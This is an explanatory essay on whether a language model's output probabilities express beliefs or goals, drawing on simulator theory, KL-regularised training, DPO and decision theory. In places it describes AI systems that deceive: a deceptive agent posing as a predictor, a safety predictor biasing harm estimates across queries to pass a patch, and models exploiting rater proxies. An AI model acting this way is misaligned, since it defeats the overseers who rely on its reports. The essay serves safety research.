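# Whether beliefs and goals can be told apart in a single output distribution

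## The claim that a sampler only reports beliefs

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next in a text. To produce writing, a program draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. People describe this procedure in two ways. Some say that the network estimates how likely each word is to follow, and that nothing in it wants anything. Others say that it chooses what to do, and that the probabilities show how strongly it leans towards each option. Both sides can agree on every probability, so they disagree about what else could make one description right and the other wrong.

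Suppose a model reads a clinical note that breaks off just before the name of a treatment, and it answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Those two numbers are its *output distribution* for that note, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible next outputs given that input. A *predictor* is a system trained to match how often each output follows each input in its data. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each input. Engineers mostly use that word for robots and game-playing programs, but mathematically a policy is the same kind of object as a predictor's table of conditional probabilities, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which of the two they describe.

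The remaining terms come from decision theory. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how strongly an agent seeks it; machine-learning researchers usually call this number a *reward*. Bayes' rule updates credences on new evidence by multiplying the old credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that the total is one. The result is the *posterior*. A *decision rule* is a procedure that turns credences and a utility function into an action, or into a distribution over actions. Credences alone are not enough to choose an action, since someone who is 70% sure of rain has no reason to carry an umbrella unless he also minds getting wet.

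### The claim at its strongest

The argument that a sampler only reports beliefs starts from pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. A program shows the network text that people have already written and penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If 70% of notes like the one above continue with A, the average penalty is about 0.61 for a network that gives A a probability of 0.7, and about 0.76 for one that gives it 0.9. The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. Pretraining doesn't use the model's own samples, so it never rewards the network for the effects of its words.

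From 2022 on, many people who found this persuasive began to call such networks simulators. On the simulator view, the network relates to the people in its text roughly as the laws of physics relate to people in the world. The laws of physics apply equally to a burglar and a policeman. Similarly, the network will continue a villain's speech or his victim's, and will drop both if the scene ends. A *simulated character*, meaning a person or agent whose text the network is producing, may have plans and desires, but on this view they belong to the character and not to the network.

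In a post titled *FAQ*, the pseudonymous writer porby defines the idea and calls systems that meet the definition *goal agnostic*. A random sample of such a system's behaviour must have only a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction and has preferences about the outside world. (By "negligible" porby means closer to the odds of guessing a text from its cryptographic hash than to one in a thousand.) It must also be impossible to describe the system as having *unconditional* preferences about the outside world. It is best described as an agent that maximises a utility function whose positive terms concern only how it maps inputs to outputs. The system can therefore be said to have a utility function, and "it wants nothing" means only that it wants nothing in the outside world.

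The requirement about random samples is there because conditional preferences can still be terrible. porby imagines a machine with a switch that selects between two programs, one that does nothing and one that writes whatever leads to the worst outcomes. The machine has no unconditional preference, since everything depends on the switch, but it would still be dangerous. A language model's prompt is a switch with vastly more positions, and porby's bet is that almost none of them select the second program. The post gives a figure of one bad position in 10^500, but only as an illustration.

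Training might produce a system like this because it weakens preferences where they make predictions worse. Suppose the data contain games by an ordinary chess player and games by someone playing antichess, where the aim is to lose one's pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects predictions about ordinary chess, those predictions get worse, and training reduces the effect. The preference remains only when the input indicates antichess. porby thinks that if the data also include other games, every other kind of human writing, computer programs and data logs, hardly any preference shared by all these sources could remain.

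The argument is good, and porby is careful to state its limits. A predictor that imitates a strong chess player produces a character with something like preferences about the board, and porby says that strongly optimising such characters would "probably not end well". More awkwardly for the argument, porby agrees that a predictor trained to copy one particular human in all conditions would not be goal agnostic, because it would show that human's unconditional preferences everywhere. The training method is the same in both cases and only the data differ, so the fact that engineers trained a system to predict cannot show that it has no goals.

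porby also concedes that any agent, including a person, can be described by a fully conditional utility function that doesn't mention the outside world, so the existence of a goal-free description proves nothing. A system counts as goal-free only if every attempt to describe it by unconditional preferences fails. No single output distribution could meet this demanding standard, because an unconditional preference is one that persists from one input to the next, and the 0.7 and 0.3 belong to one input.

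In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) turned the claim into a plan for using powerful models safely. They treat a language model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" will show, where a camera is the whole process that collects text from the world and puts it into the training data. A prompt is then evidence that a certain text exists, and the model infers what sort of world would contain that text and how the text would continue. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, which is what a real article under that title would probably say. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is a research group in the field), it wrote the opening of a report presented as containing a solution. The plan is to find prompts whose likeliest continuation is excellent work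 by humans, and to avoid prompts that would lead the model to predict some other AI, whose output might be malign.

All this assumes that the model picks each output as the best prediction available at that point, and does not, for example, skew an early answer to make later ones easier to predict. Hubinger and his co-authors acknowledge this assumption. They also list other things a language model might be internally: a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that minimises its own prediction error, or a deceptive agent that is trying to gain power. A well-trained predictor, an agent that minimises its prediction error, and a deceptive agent posing as a predictor all give A a probability of 0.7.

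### Computing, drawing and acting

People who discuss what "the model" does often conflate three things: the distribution the network computes, the step that draws an answer from it, and the effect of that answer on the world. How plausible it is to claim that nothing is chosen depends on which of the three is meant.

The claim that a sampler only reports beliefs is most plausible for the output distribution. If a network has only been pretrained, there is a clear case for reading its probabilities as estimates of frequencies. But companies usually train a network further before release, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes answers that people rate highly more probable. A probability of 0.7 may then partly reflect what raters liked. In an earlier proposal, *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby notes that GPT-4 became less well calibrated on a test of exam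 questions after further training, and suspects that most training of this kind pushes a model away from the ideal predictor. Hubinger and colleagues think that many fine-tuned models may still be well described as predictive, though they are less sure of this. The strongest form of the claim therefore applies to pretrained networks, and not automatically to the assistants that people talk to.

Ordinary software picks the word, and its operator can have it draw at random in proportion to the probabilities or always take the most probable word. Hubinger and his co-authors found that an older pretrained model, davinci, tended to repeat itself and recite memorised passages on the second setting, which is one practical reason to prefer the first. The choice of setting therefore serves a purpose, but the operator makes it. A defender of the claim can accept this, but can no longer say that the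 answer on the screen is simply the network's belief. If the draw comes out as B, the screen shows an answer to which the network gave 0.3, and a reader who sees only that answer cannot recover the 0.7.

A nurse may then act on the answer and give the patient treatment B. For a person, saying that B is the right treatment and administering it are different acts, and an observer can compare them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models lack this distinction between action and utterance, which removes one of the ordinary ways of finding out what somebody really thinks. An output's effects can also look purposeful when the network has no purpose. A model that predicts the text of a schemer will output a scheme, and the scheme works just as well if the network doesn't share the schemer's goal. porby therefore distinguishes goal-seeking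 in the text from goal-seeking by the model, and proposes to tell them apart by whether the model biases its predictions to bring about later results.

### Three readings of 0.7 and 0.3

With the steps apart, the example admits at least three readings.

The probabilities may be a *calibrated forecast*, meaning that outcomes the system gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. On this reading, 0.7 is a credence that the text continues with A, as seven in ten notes of this sort do.

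The output probabilities may instead come from a *soft maximiser*, a policy that favours actions with higher reward but does not always take the best one. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(reward / temperature), where the temperature is a parameter that controls how strongly it favours higher rewards. The 0.7 on A would then reflect a mild preference for answering A, and need not estimate how often anything happens.

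Or the system may be a *Thompson sampler*, which draws one hypothesis from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Here 0.7 is again a credence, but this time it is the system's credence that A is the best action. The system has beliefs and a goal, and its answers are random because it is uncertain how to reach that goal.

A natural thought is that the forecast reading must be the default, since an honest forecaster who is 70% sure would say A 70% of the time. He would not, if all he wanted was to be right. Suppose that he says A with probability *q* and that the draw is independent of the truth. His chance of being correct is

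0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*,

which rises with *q* all the way to *q* = 1. If he always says A, he is right 70% of the time. If he draws his answers in proportion to his credences, so that *q* = 0.7, he is right 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time. Over a thousand notes the habit of drawing costs him 120 correct answers.

The credence is the same in both cases, so something else must make him draw, such as a wish for variety, an instruction to produce typical notes, a rule for exploring, or a software setting. This shows that the forecast reading covers only the first of the three steps. It does not refute the reading, because pretraining elicits and scores the full distribution, and 0.7 is the right report there. By contrast, drawing is part of how the soft maximiser and the Thompson sampler work. That would count in their favour if the draw were otherwise unexplained, but with an ordinary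 chatbot one can look up who set the software to draw and why.

### What rests on the answer

Some safety cases depend on which reading is right. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, observes that an agent can be dangerous through its goals or through its beliefs. A drone may be sent to deliver a bomb, but even if its goal is harmless, it will set a pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway. The remedies also differ, because better data should improve the 0.7 if it is a poor forecast, but a system with perfect data may still give it if it expresses a preference. Levine wants definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure either one in an AI system, or to show that it is absent.

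Scientist AI depends on the distinction between beliefs and goals more than any other design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a system that only answers questions with probabilities, and compares it to a pretrained language model, which the paper considers not goal-directed because it does not act to push its environment towards a preferred state. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are warier of ordinary language models and think that a model trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives. Their own predictor, which they call disinterested, is meant to avoid this. Its training data mark most sentences as things that somebody claimed, so that an expressed goal becomes a fact to explain, and no step of its training may depend on what happens after anyone uses its predictions.

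Such a predictor could then supervise systems that do act. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the surrounding software allows the patch only if the estimates clear a safety threshold. This arrangement depends on interpreting the estimates correctly. If the estimated probability of harm is a forecast, its errors should mostly be scattered, whereas a predictor with a stake in the patch could lower its estimates for this and every related query. Bengio and colleagues base their proof on that difference. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and they argue that training which never rewards consequences is very unlikely to produce one. The proof relies on assumptions about the training process and the rarity of such predictors. It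 does not cover ordinary prediction errors or human misuse, and it does not stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent.

Not everyone thinks there is a fact to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) holds that attributions of goals are conceptually unclear and that nobody can probe a system for its goals directly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* allows that several attributions of belief and goal may predict the same behaviour in every situation of interest, with no ground truth to choose between them, though it does not conclude that beliefs are meaningless. These doubts are reasonable, but the three readings of the clinical note do not obviously agree in every situation. They agree on one input, for which only the two probabilities have been observed so far. What further evidence, from other inputs, changed consequences or inside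 the network, would distinguish a forecaster, a soft maximiser and a Thompson sampler?

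## Writing any output distribution as the pursuit of a reward

The soft maximiser described above answers A with probability 0.7 because it mildly prefers A. We can describe a network the same way without first finding such a preference in it. For any distribution with no zeros, a short calculation gives a reward for which that distribution is the best possible policy. A language model's output distribution has no zeros, because the model's last step exponentiates a score for each possible word and an exponential is never exactly zero. It is harder to say whether the resulting reward tells us anything about the network.

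### A reward for every distribution

Let *p(a)* be the probability that a policy gives to action *a*, and *r(a)* the reward for that action. A policy that maximised expected reward alone would always take the action with the highest reward, so a mixture of answers needs a second term in the objective. The usual choice is *entropy*, *H(p)* = −Σ *p(a)* log *p(a)*, which measures how spread out a distribution is. (Logarithms here are natural ones.) Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. The soft maximiser then maximises

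Σ *p(a)* *r(a)* + *T* *H(p)*,

where *T* is the temperature. To find the best policy, define *q(a)* = exp(*r(a)*/*T*) / *Z*, with *Z* chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives *r(a)* = *T* log *q(a)* + *T* log *Z*, and putting this into the objective turns it into

*T* log *Z* − *T* Σ *p(a)* log(*p(a)*/*q(a)*).

The sum in the last term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of *p* from *q*, or KL(*p*‖*q*). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The only optimal policy is therefore *p* = *q*.

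Conversely, any output distribution *p* is the optimum for the reward *r(a)* = *T* log *p(a)* + constant, because exp(*r(a)*/*T*) is then proportional to *p(a)*, which makes *q* equal to *p*. The constant adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't affect the optimum.

In the clinical note, let *T* = 1 and give B a reward of zero. A then has a reward of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. A policy that always answers A scores 0.847 on the combined objective, one that gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1 scores 1.088, and the actual distribution of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 1.204, which is the maximum. But at *T* = 0.1 a reward gap of 0.085 produces the same two probabilities, and at *T* = 10 the gap has to be 8.47. The distribution fixes only the ratio of reward to temperature, so anyone who says how strongly the network prefers A has assumed a temperature. The temperature setting in chat software doesn't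 help determine it, because that setting only sharpens or flattens the distribution the network has already computed.

Some researchers put this calculation to practical use. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that one can recover an "endogenous reward", equivalent to the log-probability of each word, from a network trained only to predict the next word. The proof makes the large assumption that the people who wrote the training text were near-optimal experts. Seven in ten notes may continue with A because seven in ten of the patients needed A, not because the doctors preferred it. Even if the doctors did prefer A, the reward would describe their preference rather than the network's. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and presents the recovered reward as unique. But this uniqueness depends on assuming entropy maximisation and then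 picking the smallest reward that fits the data, and a different convention would give a different reward.

### The choice of a reference distribution

Entropy rewards an even spread over all possible outputs, and for a language model that is an odd default, since nearly all sequences of words are gibberish. When engineers train a model on human ratings, they usually penalise it for moving away from the distribution it had before. That earlier distribution is the *reference distribution*, *p0*. The objective becomes

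Σ *p(a)* *r(a)* − *b* KL(*p*‖*p0*),

where *b* sets the price of moving. The same steps as before, with *q(a)* = *p0(a)* exp(*r(a)*/*b*) / *Z*, turn this into *b* log *Z* − *b* KL(*p*‖*q*), so the best policy is

*p(a)* = *p0(a)* exp(*r(a)*/*b*) / *Z*.

Solving for the reward gives *r(a)* = *b* log(*p(a)*/*p0(a)*) + constant. With an even reference this is the earlier formula again, and *b* plays the part of the temperature. With any other reference the answer changes, as the clinical note shows when *b* = 1:

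| Reference probabilities of A and B | log(0.7/*p0*(A)) | log(0.3/*p0*(B)) | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.336 | −0.511 | A, by 0.847 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.251 | 1.099 | B, by 1.35 |

The output probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B in every row. In the last row, the inferred goal favours B even though the network answers A more than twice as often, because the default favoured A even more. Similarly, a man who drinks coffee on 70% of mornings may seem fond of it even if he is trying to cut down from 90%.

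For any reward *r*, the reference *p0(a)* proportional to *p(a)* exp(−*r(a)*/*b*) makes the observed distribution optimal. For example, we can attribute to the network a preference of size 5 for B by assuming a reference that gives A a probability of 0.997. A single output distribution therefore doesn't determine the size or the direction of the goal.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds a widely used training method on the formula. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the method assumes that they prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), a logistic function of *d*, the first answer's reward minus the second's. The unknown *Z* is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Engineers can therefore substitute *b* log(*p*/*p0*) for the reward and fit the network to the raters' comparisons without building a separate model of the reward. The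 paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", but the reward is not a hidden goal that the method discovered, because it exists only relative to a reference and a value of *b* that the engineers chose.

Even then the reward is not fully determined. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. So we can tell from the log-ratios that training shifted the network towards B on this note, but not whether the network would rather receive this note than another. A system with such a preference would have a reason to influence what people ask it.

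### The same formula as Bayes' rule

The formula for the best policy multiplies *p0(a)* by exp(*r(a)*/*b*) and rescales, just as Bayes' rule does with a prior and a likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the model after training as the posterior. In the third row of the table, the prior is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the evidence is 3.86 times as likely under B as under A. Multiplying gives relative weights of 0.9 and 0.386, which rescale to 0.7 and 0.3.

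The framework called *control as inference* introduces an imaginary event, "success", whose probability rises with the reward, and infers which actions were likely taken given that success occurred. The posterior is then the distribution over answers given that the answer was good by the raters' standards. Conditioning on success adds no new information about the patient. One can call the posterior a belief, but it is a belief about a hypothetical case, and it already includes the raters' preferences.

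The Bayesian reading also makes it clear that training and filtering can produce the same distribution. Suppose an operator wants a model never to swear. Korbak and his co-authors express this by setting the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and rescaling the rest. The operator could train the network towards that distribution, or leave the network unchanged and redraw any sample that contains a swear word. A filter can also express a softer preference. If a network gives A and B equal probability, and a filter keeps every A but discards four out of seven B's at random before drawing again, readers will see A 70% of the time. The rewarded network in the table's first row has the same output distribution as this filtered network, whose weights never changed.

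Korbak and his co-authors argue that the Bayesian description is the better one, and that "calling it RL is just a redescription". First, without the penalty, reinforcement learning drives a model towards the single text with the highest reward, even if the reward is perfect and the search is exhaustive. Second, a related method gives comparable results by bringing a model close to a target distribution, without maximising a reward in the relevant sense. So the training seems to work because it matches a distribution rather than because it maximises reward.

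This is a sound account of the training method, but the equation holds in both directions, so someone could reply that calling the method Bayesian inference is just a redescription too. The paper also concedes that the Bayesian view does not yet explain why expected reward in real training runs grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

Hubinger and colleagues note that, in practice, training with an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. A real model is therefore at best near the posterior, and a reward calculated as if the model were exactly there will be somewhat wrong.

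*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Sergey Levine, 2018) shows that maximising reward plus entropy is the same as exact inference only when actions have predictable effects. When chance affects the results, it matches only an approximate kind of inference. For example, many people who became rich overnight had bought a lottery ticket, so a system that infers actions from sudden wealth will favour buying tickets. A system that chooses actions for their expected results will not, because most tickets lose. Exact inference treats good luck as more likely once success is assumed, while the approximate version has to hold the odds of the lottery fixed.

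Inferring an answer from success and choosing an answer for its results can differ when the outcome depends partly on luck, as a patient's recovery does. The two hardly differ for text alone, because adding a word to a page has a perfectly predictable effect on the page. Outcomes beyond the text are therefore a more promising place to look for a difference than the text itself.

### Goals written as distributions

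So far the goal has been a reward, which the calculation has turned into probabilities. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, represents both beliefs and goals as probabilities from the start. Lionel Levine, in his survey for mathematicians, describes an agent that has a model of the world and a *goal distribution* *g*, which gives high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive. The *surprise* of an observation *x* is −log *g(x)*. For example, if a creature's goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C, being cold has high surprise, so the creature puts on a coat to reduce it.

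If the utility of a sequence of observations is *u* = Σ log *g(x)*, minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. For example, if *g* assigns a patient's recovery a probability of 0.99 and the alternative 0.01, the utility of recovery is higher by log 99, or about 4.6. Conversely, any bounded utility over observations is the logarithm of some goal distribution plus a constant.

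Active inference adds a second term, which favours policies whose observations will give the agent more information about the hidden state of the world. An active-inference agent values the information from a blood test directly, whereas an ordinary utility maximiser values it only because it may improve the treatment. This term, together with a goal distribution separate from the agent's predictions, answers an old objection to the theory, that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise would sit in a dark, quiet room.

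A belief and a goal can both be written as a list of probabilities, and the probabilities alone don't show which one they represent. The two differ in how an agent responds when the world doesn't match them. If an agent expects and wants a patient to recover, and the patient doesn't, the agent revises its belief but keeps its goal and tries another treatment.

The 0.7 and 0.3 need not themselves be a goal distribution. If they were, and the agent simply minimised expected surprise, it would answer A every time, since A is the less surprising answer. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, write expected return as a constant minus the *cross-entropy* between what happens and the distribution that encodes the returns. Cross-entropy is the average length of a description of what happens in a code designed for that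 distribution, so it is lowest when the most likely outcome happens every time. To answer A only 70% of the time, the agent has to try to *match* its goal distribution, which brings back the entropy term. According to *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020), active inference, pure inference and expected utility differ mainly in how they treat the desired distribution.

*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) borrows the idea but not the whole theory. A *goal-model* is the same type of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be. We can therefore speak of the distance between a belief and a goal, and of moving towards the goal. A utility function doesn't allow this. Ngo thinks utility functions are "global but shallow", because they score every possible world by a few simple features, whereas goal-models are "local but deep". For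 example, an architect may have a detailed sense of the ideal cathedral but be unable to say how a 60% chance of one flawed cathedral compares with a 40% chance of another.

Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits that he doesn't know what a world-model is. He doubts that a distribution over observations captures one. He compares this to defining a parliament as a device that emits laws at random with certain probabilities, which is true but leaves out the bargaining that produces the laws. The same objection applies to every formula in this area, because a formula for the output distribution leaves out how the network computes it.

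A comment under *On Goal-Models* describes a *decision transformer*, a network trained to predict recordings of behaviour, such as people playing video games. An operator specifies that the player eventually wins, then samples the moves the network predicts. The network plays decently, although it contains no reward function and its beliefs never change. But it doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to lead to a win, and it treats what accompanies winning as a cause of winning. Predicting successful behaviour therefore differs from planning for success, even when both lead to the same move. The lottery example has the same structure.

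### Whether such a reward explains anything

If every distribution maximises some reward, we learn little by finding one that a given distribution maximises. The best-known version of this objection comes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. According to coherence arguments, if an agent doesn't act as though it were maximising expected utility, some other strategy beats the one it is using. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sums up Shah's reply in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* constructs a utility function for any behaviour by ranking what the agent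 did above everything else it could have done.

The reward *T* log *p(a)* applies the same trick to probabilities. With two possible answers, the distribution contains one free number and so does the reward, once *T* is fixed, so nothing follows from the reward that didn't already follow from the distribution. A bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time is also a soft maximiser, with a reward 0.847 higher for heads than for tails when *T* = 1, but nobody thinks the coin has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes more generally that ascribing a goal shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

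The objection defeats the use of the formula as proof that language models have goals, but it doesn't support the opposite claim. The bent coin can equally be described as a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in heads, and that description is just as empty. Comparing the 0.7 with the frequencies in the data tests whether the forecast is accurate, but a soft maximiser whose reward equalled the logarithm of those frequencies would pass the same test at *T* = 1.

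Attributing a reward to a system becomes informative when some rewards are ruled out. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows this for goals that unfold over time. It defines a goal as a set of preferences between distributions over whole histories. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility, some reward always represents them, because one can reward each step by the amount it adds to utility. That reward may depend on the entire history. A reward that depends only on the latest step exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, which governs how a preference between two histories changes when the same step precedes both. Some goals violate this axiom, so learning that a system's goal satisfies it is informative. Bowling and colleagues also warn that defining goals by behaviour reduces computation to "re-expressing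 the policy in a different form". Other researchers require goals to be informative by using a score that penalises empty ones.

porby's writing suggests a different restriction, based on what the reward is about. In *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, he observes that a predictor in training has a correct answer to compare with every output. A chess program may have to finish a game before it learns whether its first move was any good, but a network learning to predict a thousand-word text gets a thousand immediate evaluations. He treats these as a very dense reward, and argues that the more constraints training imposes, the fewer undesired goals remain compatible with it. This fits the utility function over outputs described in *FAQ*: a system that already has complete control over what it values has no default incentive to act on the world.

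This reply gives the reward some content, since a preference about words on a page differs from a preference about patients. But pretraining averages the log-probability, log *p(a)*, over words that other people wrote, whereas the soft maximiser averages its reward over its own outputs. Saying that a pretrained network "pursues" log-probability confuses these two averages. porby's argument also concerns which goals are compatible with the training data, and a network with some other goal could still predict all of that data very well.

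### What a training history adds

Shah's objection applies to a reward inferred from behaviour alone, but engineers usually know more than the behaviour. They have a saved copy of the model from before reward training, which gives them *p0*, they chose *b* themselves, and they have the ratings.

When the saved copy and *b* are known, the calculation can be tested against the raters' choices and proved wrong. Suppose the saved copy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clinical note, the trained model gives 0.7 and 0.3, and *b* was 1. The formula yields a reward gap of 1.35 in favour of B. Under the logistic assumption, raters who compared the two answers should have preferred B about 79% of the time. If the engineers had set *b* to 0.1, the figure would be 53%. Someone can check this prediction against the recorded ratings. That would be impossible with an arbitrarily chosen temperature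 and reference, and the bent coin has no comparable record.

The record also settles what sort of objective a network was trained on. It shows whether the network was only pretrained, which supports reading 0.7 as an estimate of a frequency, or whether later training on ratings also changed the number. The recorded objective may differ from the one the engineers intended. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which raters agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time, and point out that a model of the raters' preferences is always a proxy that a language model can learn to exploit.

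The formula may not recover even the reward used in past training. It assumes that training reached its optimum, but the ideal posterior may be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can produce. Training on one set of prompts can also change answers to others. The move from 0.9 to 0.7 may be a side effect of ratings on quite different notes. In that case, *b* log(*p*/*p0*) measures how far the probabilities moved, not the reward anyone gave for this note.

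Even a complete and accurate training record would not show what the trained network pursues, if it pursues anything. Lionel Levine warns against assuming that a system trained to maximise a reward will seek that reward once in use. Often it does not, especially where conditions differ from those in training. Suppose that raters did prefer B on notes like this one. The network may have become better at estimating which treatment works, because the raters were doctors and B was usually right. It may have learned to give whatever answer raters will approve of, or to favour answers that sound cautious, as B does. Each of these changes would raise the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.3 and leave the same entries in the training log. But they would produce different answers on a note where the raters are known to be wrong, or where the cautious-sounding treatment is the dangerous one.

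## Why choices alone do not fix both probabilities and utilities

One answer to one clinical note gives an observer very little information, and collecting more answers is not enough to separate an agent's credences from its utilities. Decision theorists have worked out the most favourable case, in which the observer knows what the agent would choose from every possible set of options. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage hoped to infer credences and utilities separately from such a record, but doing so requires an assumption that cannot be tested using the choices themselves.

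### Measuring belief by betting

In Savage's theory, a *state* is a way the world may turn out, such as rain or dry weather, and an *act* assigns a prize to each state. The agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The observer sees only these preferences and has to infer the agent's credences and utilities from them.

Ramsey's method starts with an event that works like a fair coin. Suppose a gambler will get one prize on heads and another on tails, and whatever the prizes are, he doesn't mind which goes with which. His credence in heads must be 1/2, since otherwise he would want the better prize on the likelier side. An observer can now use the coin to measure his utilities. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0 and winning £100 a utility of 1. If the gambler is indifferent between £40 for certain and a coin toss that pays £100 on heads, then £40 has a utility of 0.5. Once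 the observer has measured enough utilities, he can use them to measure other credences. If the gambler is indifferent between a sum with utility 0.3 and a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, his credence in rain is 0.3.

Savage does not use the coin. He asks which of two events the agent would rather have a prize depend on, and one of his axioms requires the answer to be the same whatever the prize. With infinitely many states, his axioms yield exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

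Both methods assume that a prize is worth the same in every state, which is often false. If a man has little use for money when he is ill, he will pay little for a ticket that pays out if he falls ill, and an observer will conclude that he thinks illness is unlikely.

### Two people who always choose alike

Anna thinks there is a 0.3 chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day lowers her utility by 1, and getting wet without one lowers it by 4. Her expected utility is 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7 if she takes the umbrella and 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2 if she leaves it, so she takes it. Ben thinks there is a 0.6 chance of rain. Getting wet lowers his utility by only 2, but carrying an umbrella on a dry day lowers it by 1.75. His expected utility is 0.4 × (−1.75) = −0.7 with the umbrella and 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 without it, the same as Anna's, so he takes it too.

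Other choices won't distinguish Anna from Ben either. Ben's credence in rain is twice Anna's, and his utilities in rain are half of hers. His credence in dry weather is 4/7 of hers, and his utilities in dry weather are 7/4 of hers. Expected utility depends only on the product of credence and utility in each kind of weather, so Ben and Anna give the same value to every act.

Bets alone don't reveal a person's credences. Suppose Anna's credence in rain is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.6. £1 is worth 1 unit to Anna in any weather, but to Ben it is worth 0.5 units in rain and 1.75 in dry weather. Anna is indifferent between getting £7 if it rains and £3 if it stays dry, since 0.3 × 7 and 0.7 × 3 are both 2.1. Ben is indifferent too, since 0.6 × 3.5 and 0.4 × 5.25 are also 2.1. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same in all weather will infer that both have a credence of 0.3, when Ben's is 0.6.

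*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives the general method. Suppose one description of the agent assigns credence *p(s)* to each state *s*. We can replace these credences with any other nonzero probabilities *q(s)* if we also multiply every utility in state *s* by *p(s)*/*q(s)*. The product of probability and utility stays the same in each state, so the new description fits every choice that the old one fitted. For example, we could set Ben's credence in rain to 0.01 or 0.99.

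Savage's axioms do exclude some kinds of state-dependence. For example, nobody who satisfies them can prefer soup to ice cream in cold weather and ice cream to soup in hot weather. But they don't exclude Ben, who prefers £2 to £1 in all weathers, though by a margin that depends on the weather. No further axiom about preferences could exclude him without also excluding Anna, because their preferences are the same.

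The assumption is also less definite than it sounds. Baccelli explains an example from the statisticians Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) in which prizes come in dollars or francs. A franc will be worth one dollar if some event E happens and two dollars if it doesn't. A trader who values a dollar if E happens as much as a dollar if it doesn't seems to have a credence of 1/2 in E. But the same trader values two francs if E happens as much as one franc if it doesn't, because each prize would be worth two dollars. Measured in francs, she accepts odds of two to one, which makes her credence in E 1/3. An observer has to decide which currency keeps its value whether or not E happens, because her choices don't show which one does. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls state-independent utility a "convention" with no consequences for choice.

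Ramsey saw that the agent might care about the coin itself, so he required an event that the agent doesn't care about either way. Baccelli objects that this mostly assumes the problem away. An observer can see that the agent doesn't mind swapping the prizes between heads and tails, but can infer a credence of 1/2 only by assuming that each prize is worth the same to the agent on heads as on tails.

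### When probability and utility rotate into each other

Savage's record of preferences already covers every assignment of prizes to states, including some that could never happen. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of an option that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin controls the weather, so an agent who ranks this option has to imagine a world with different causes.

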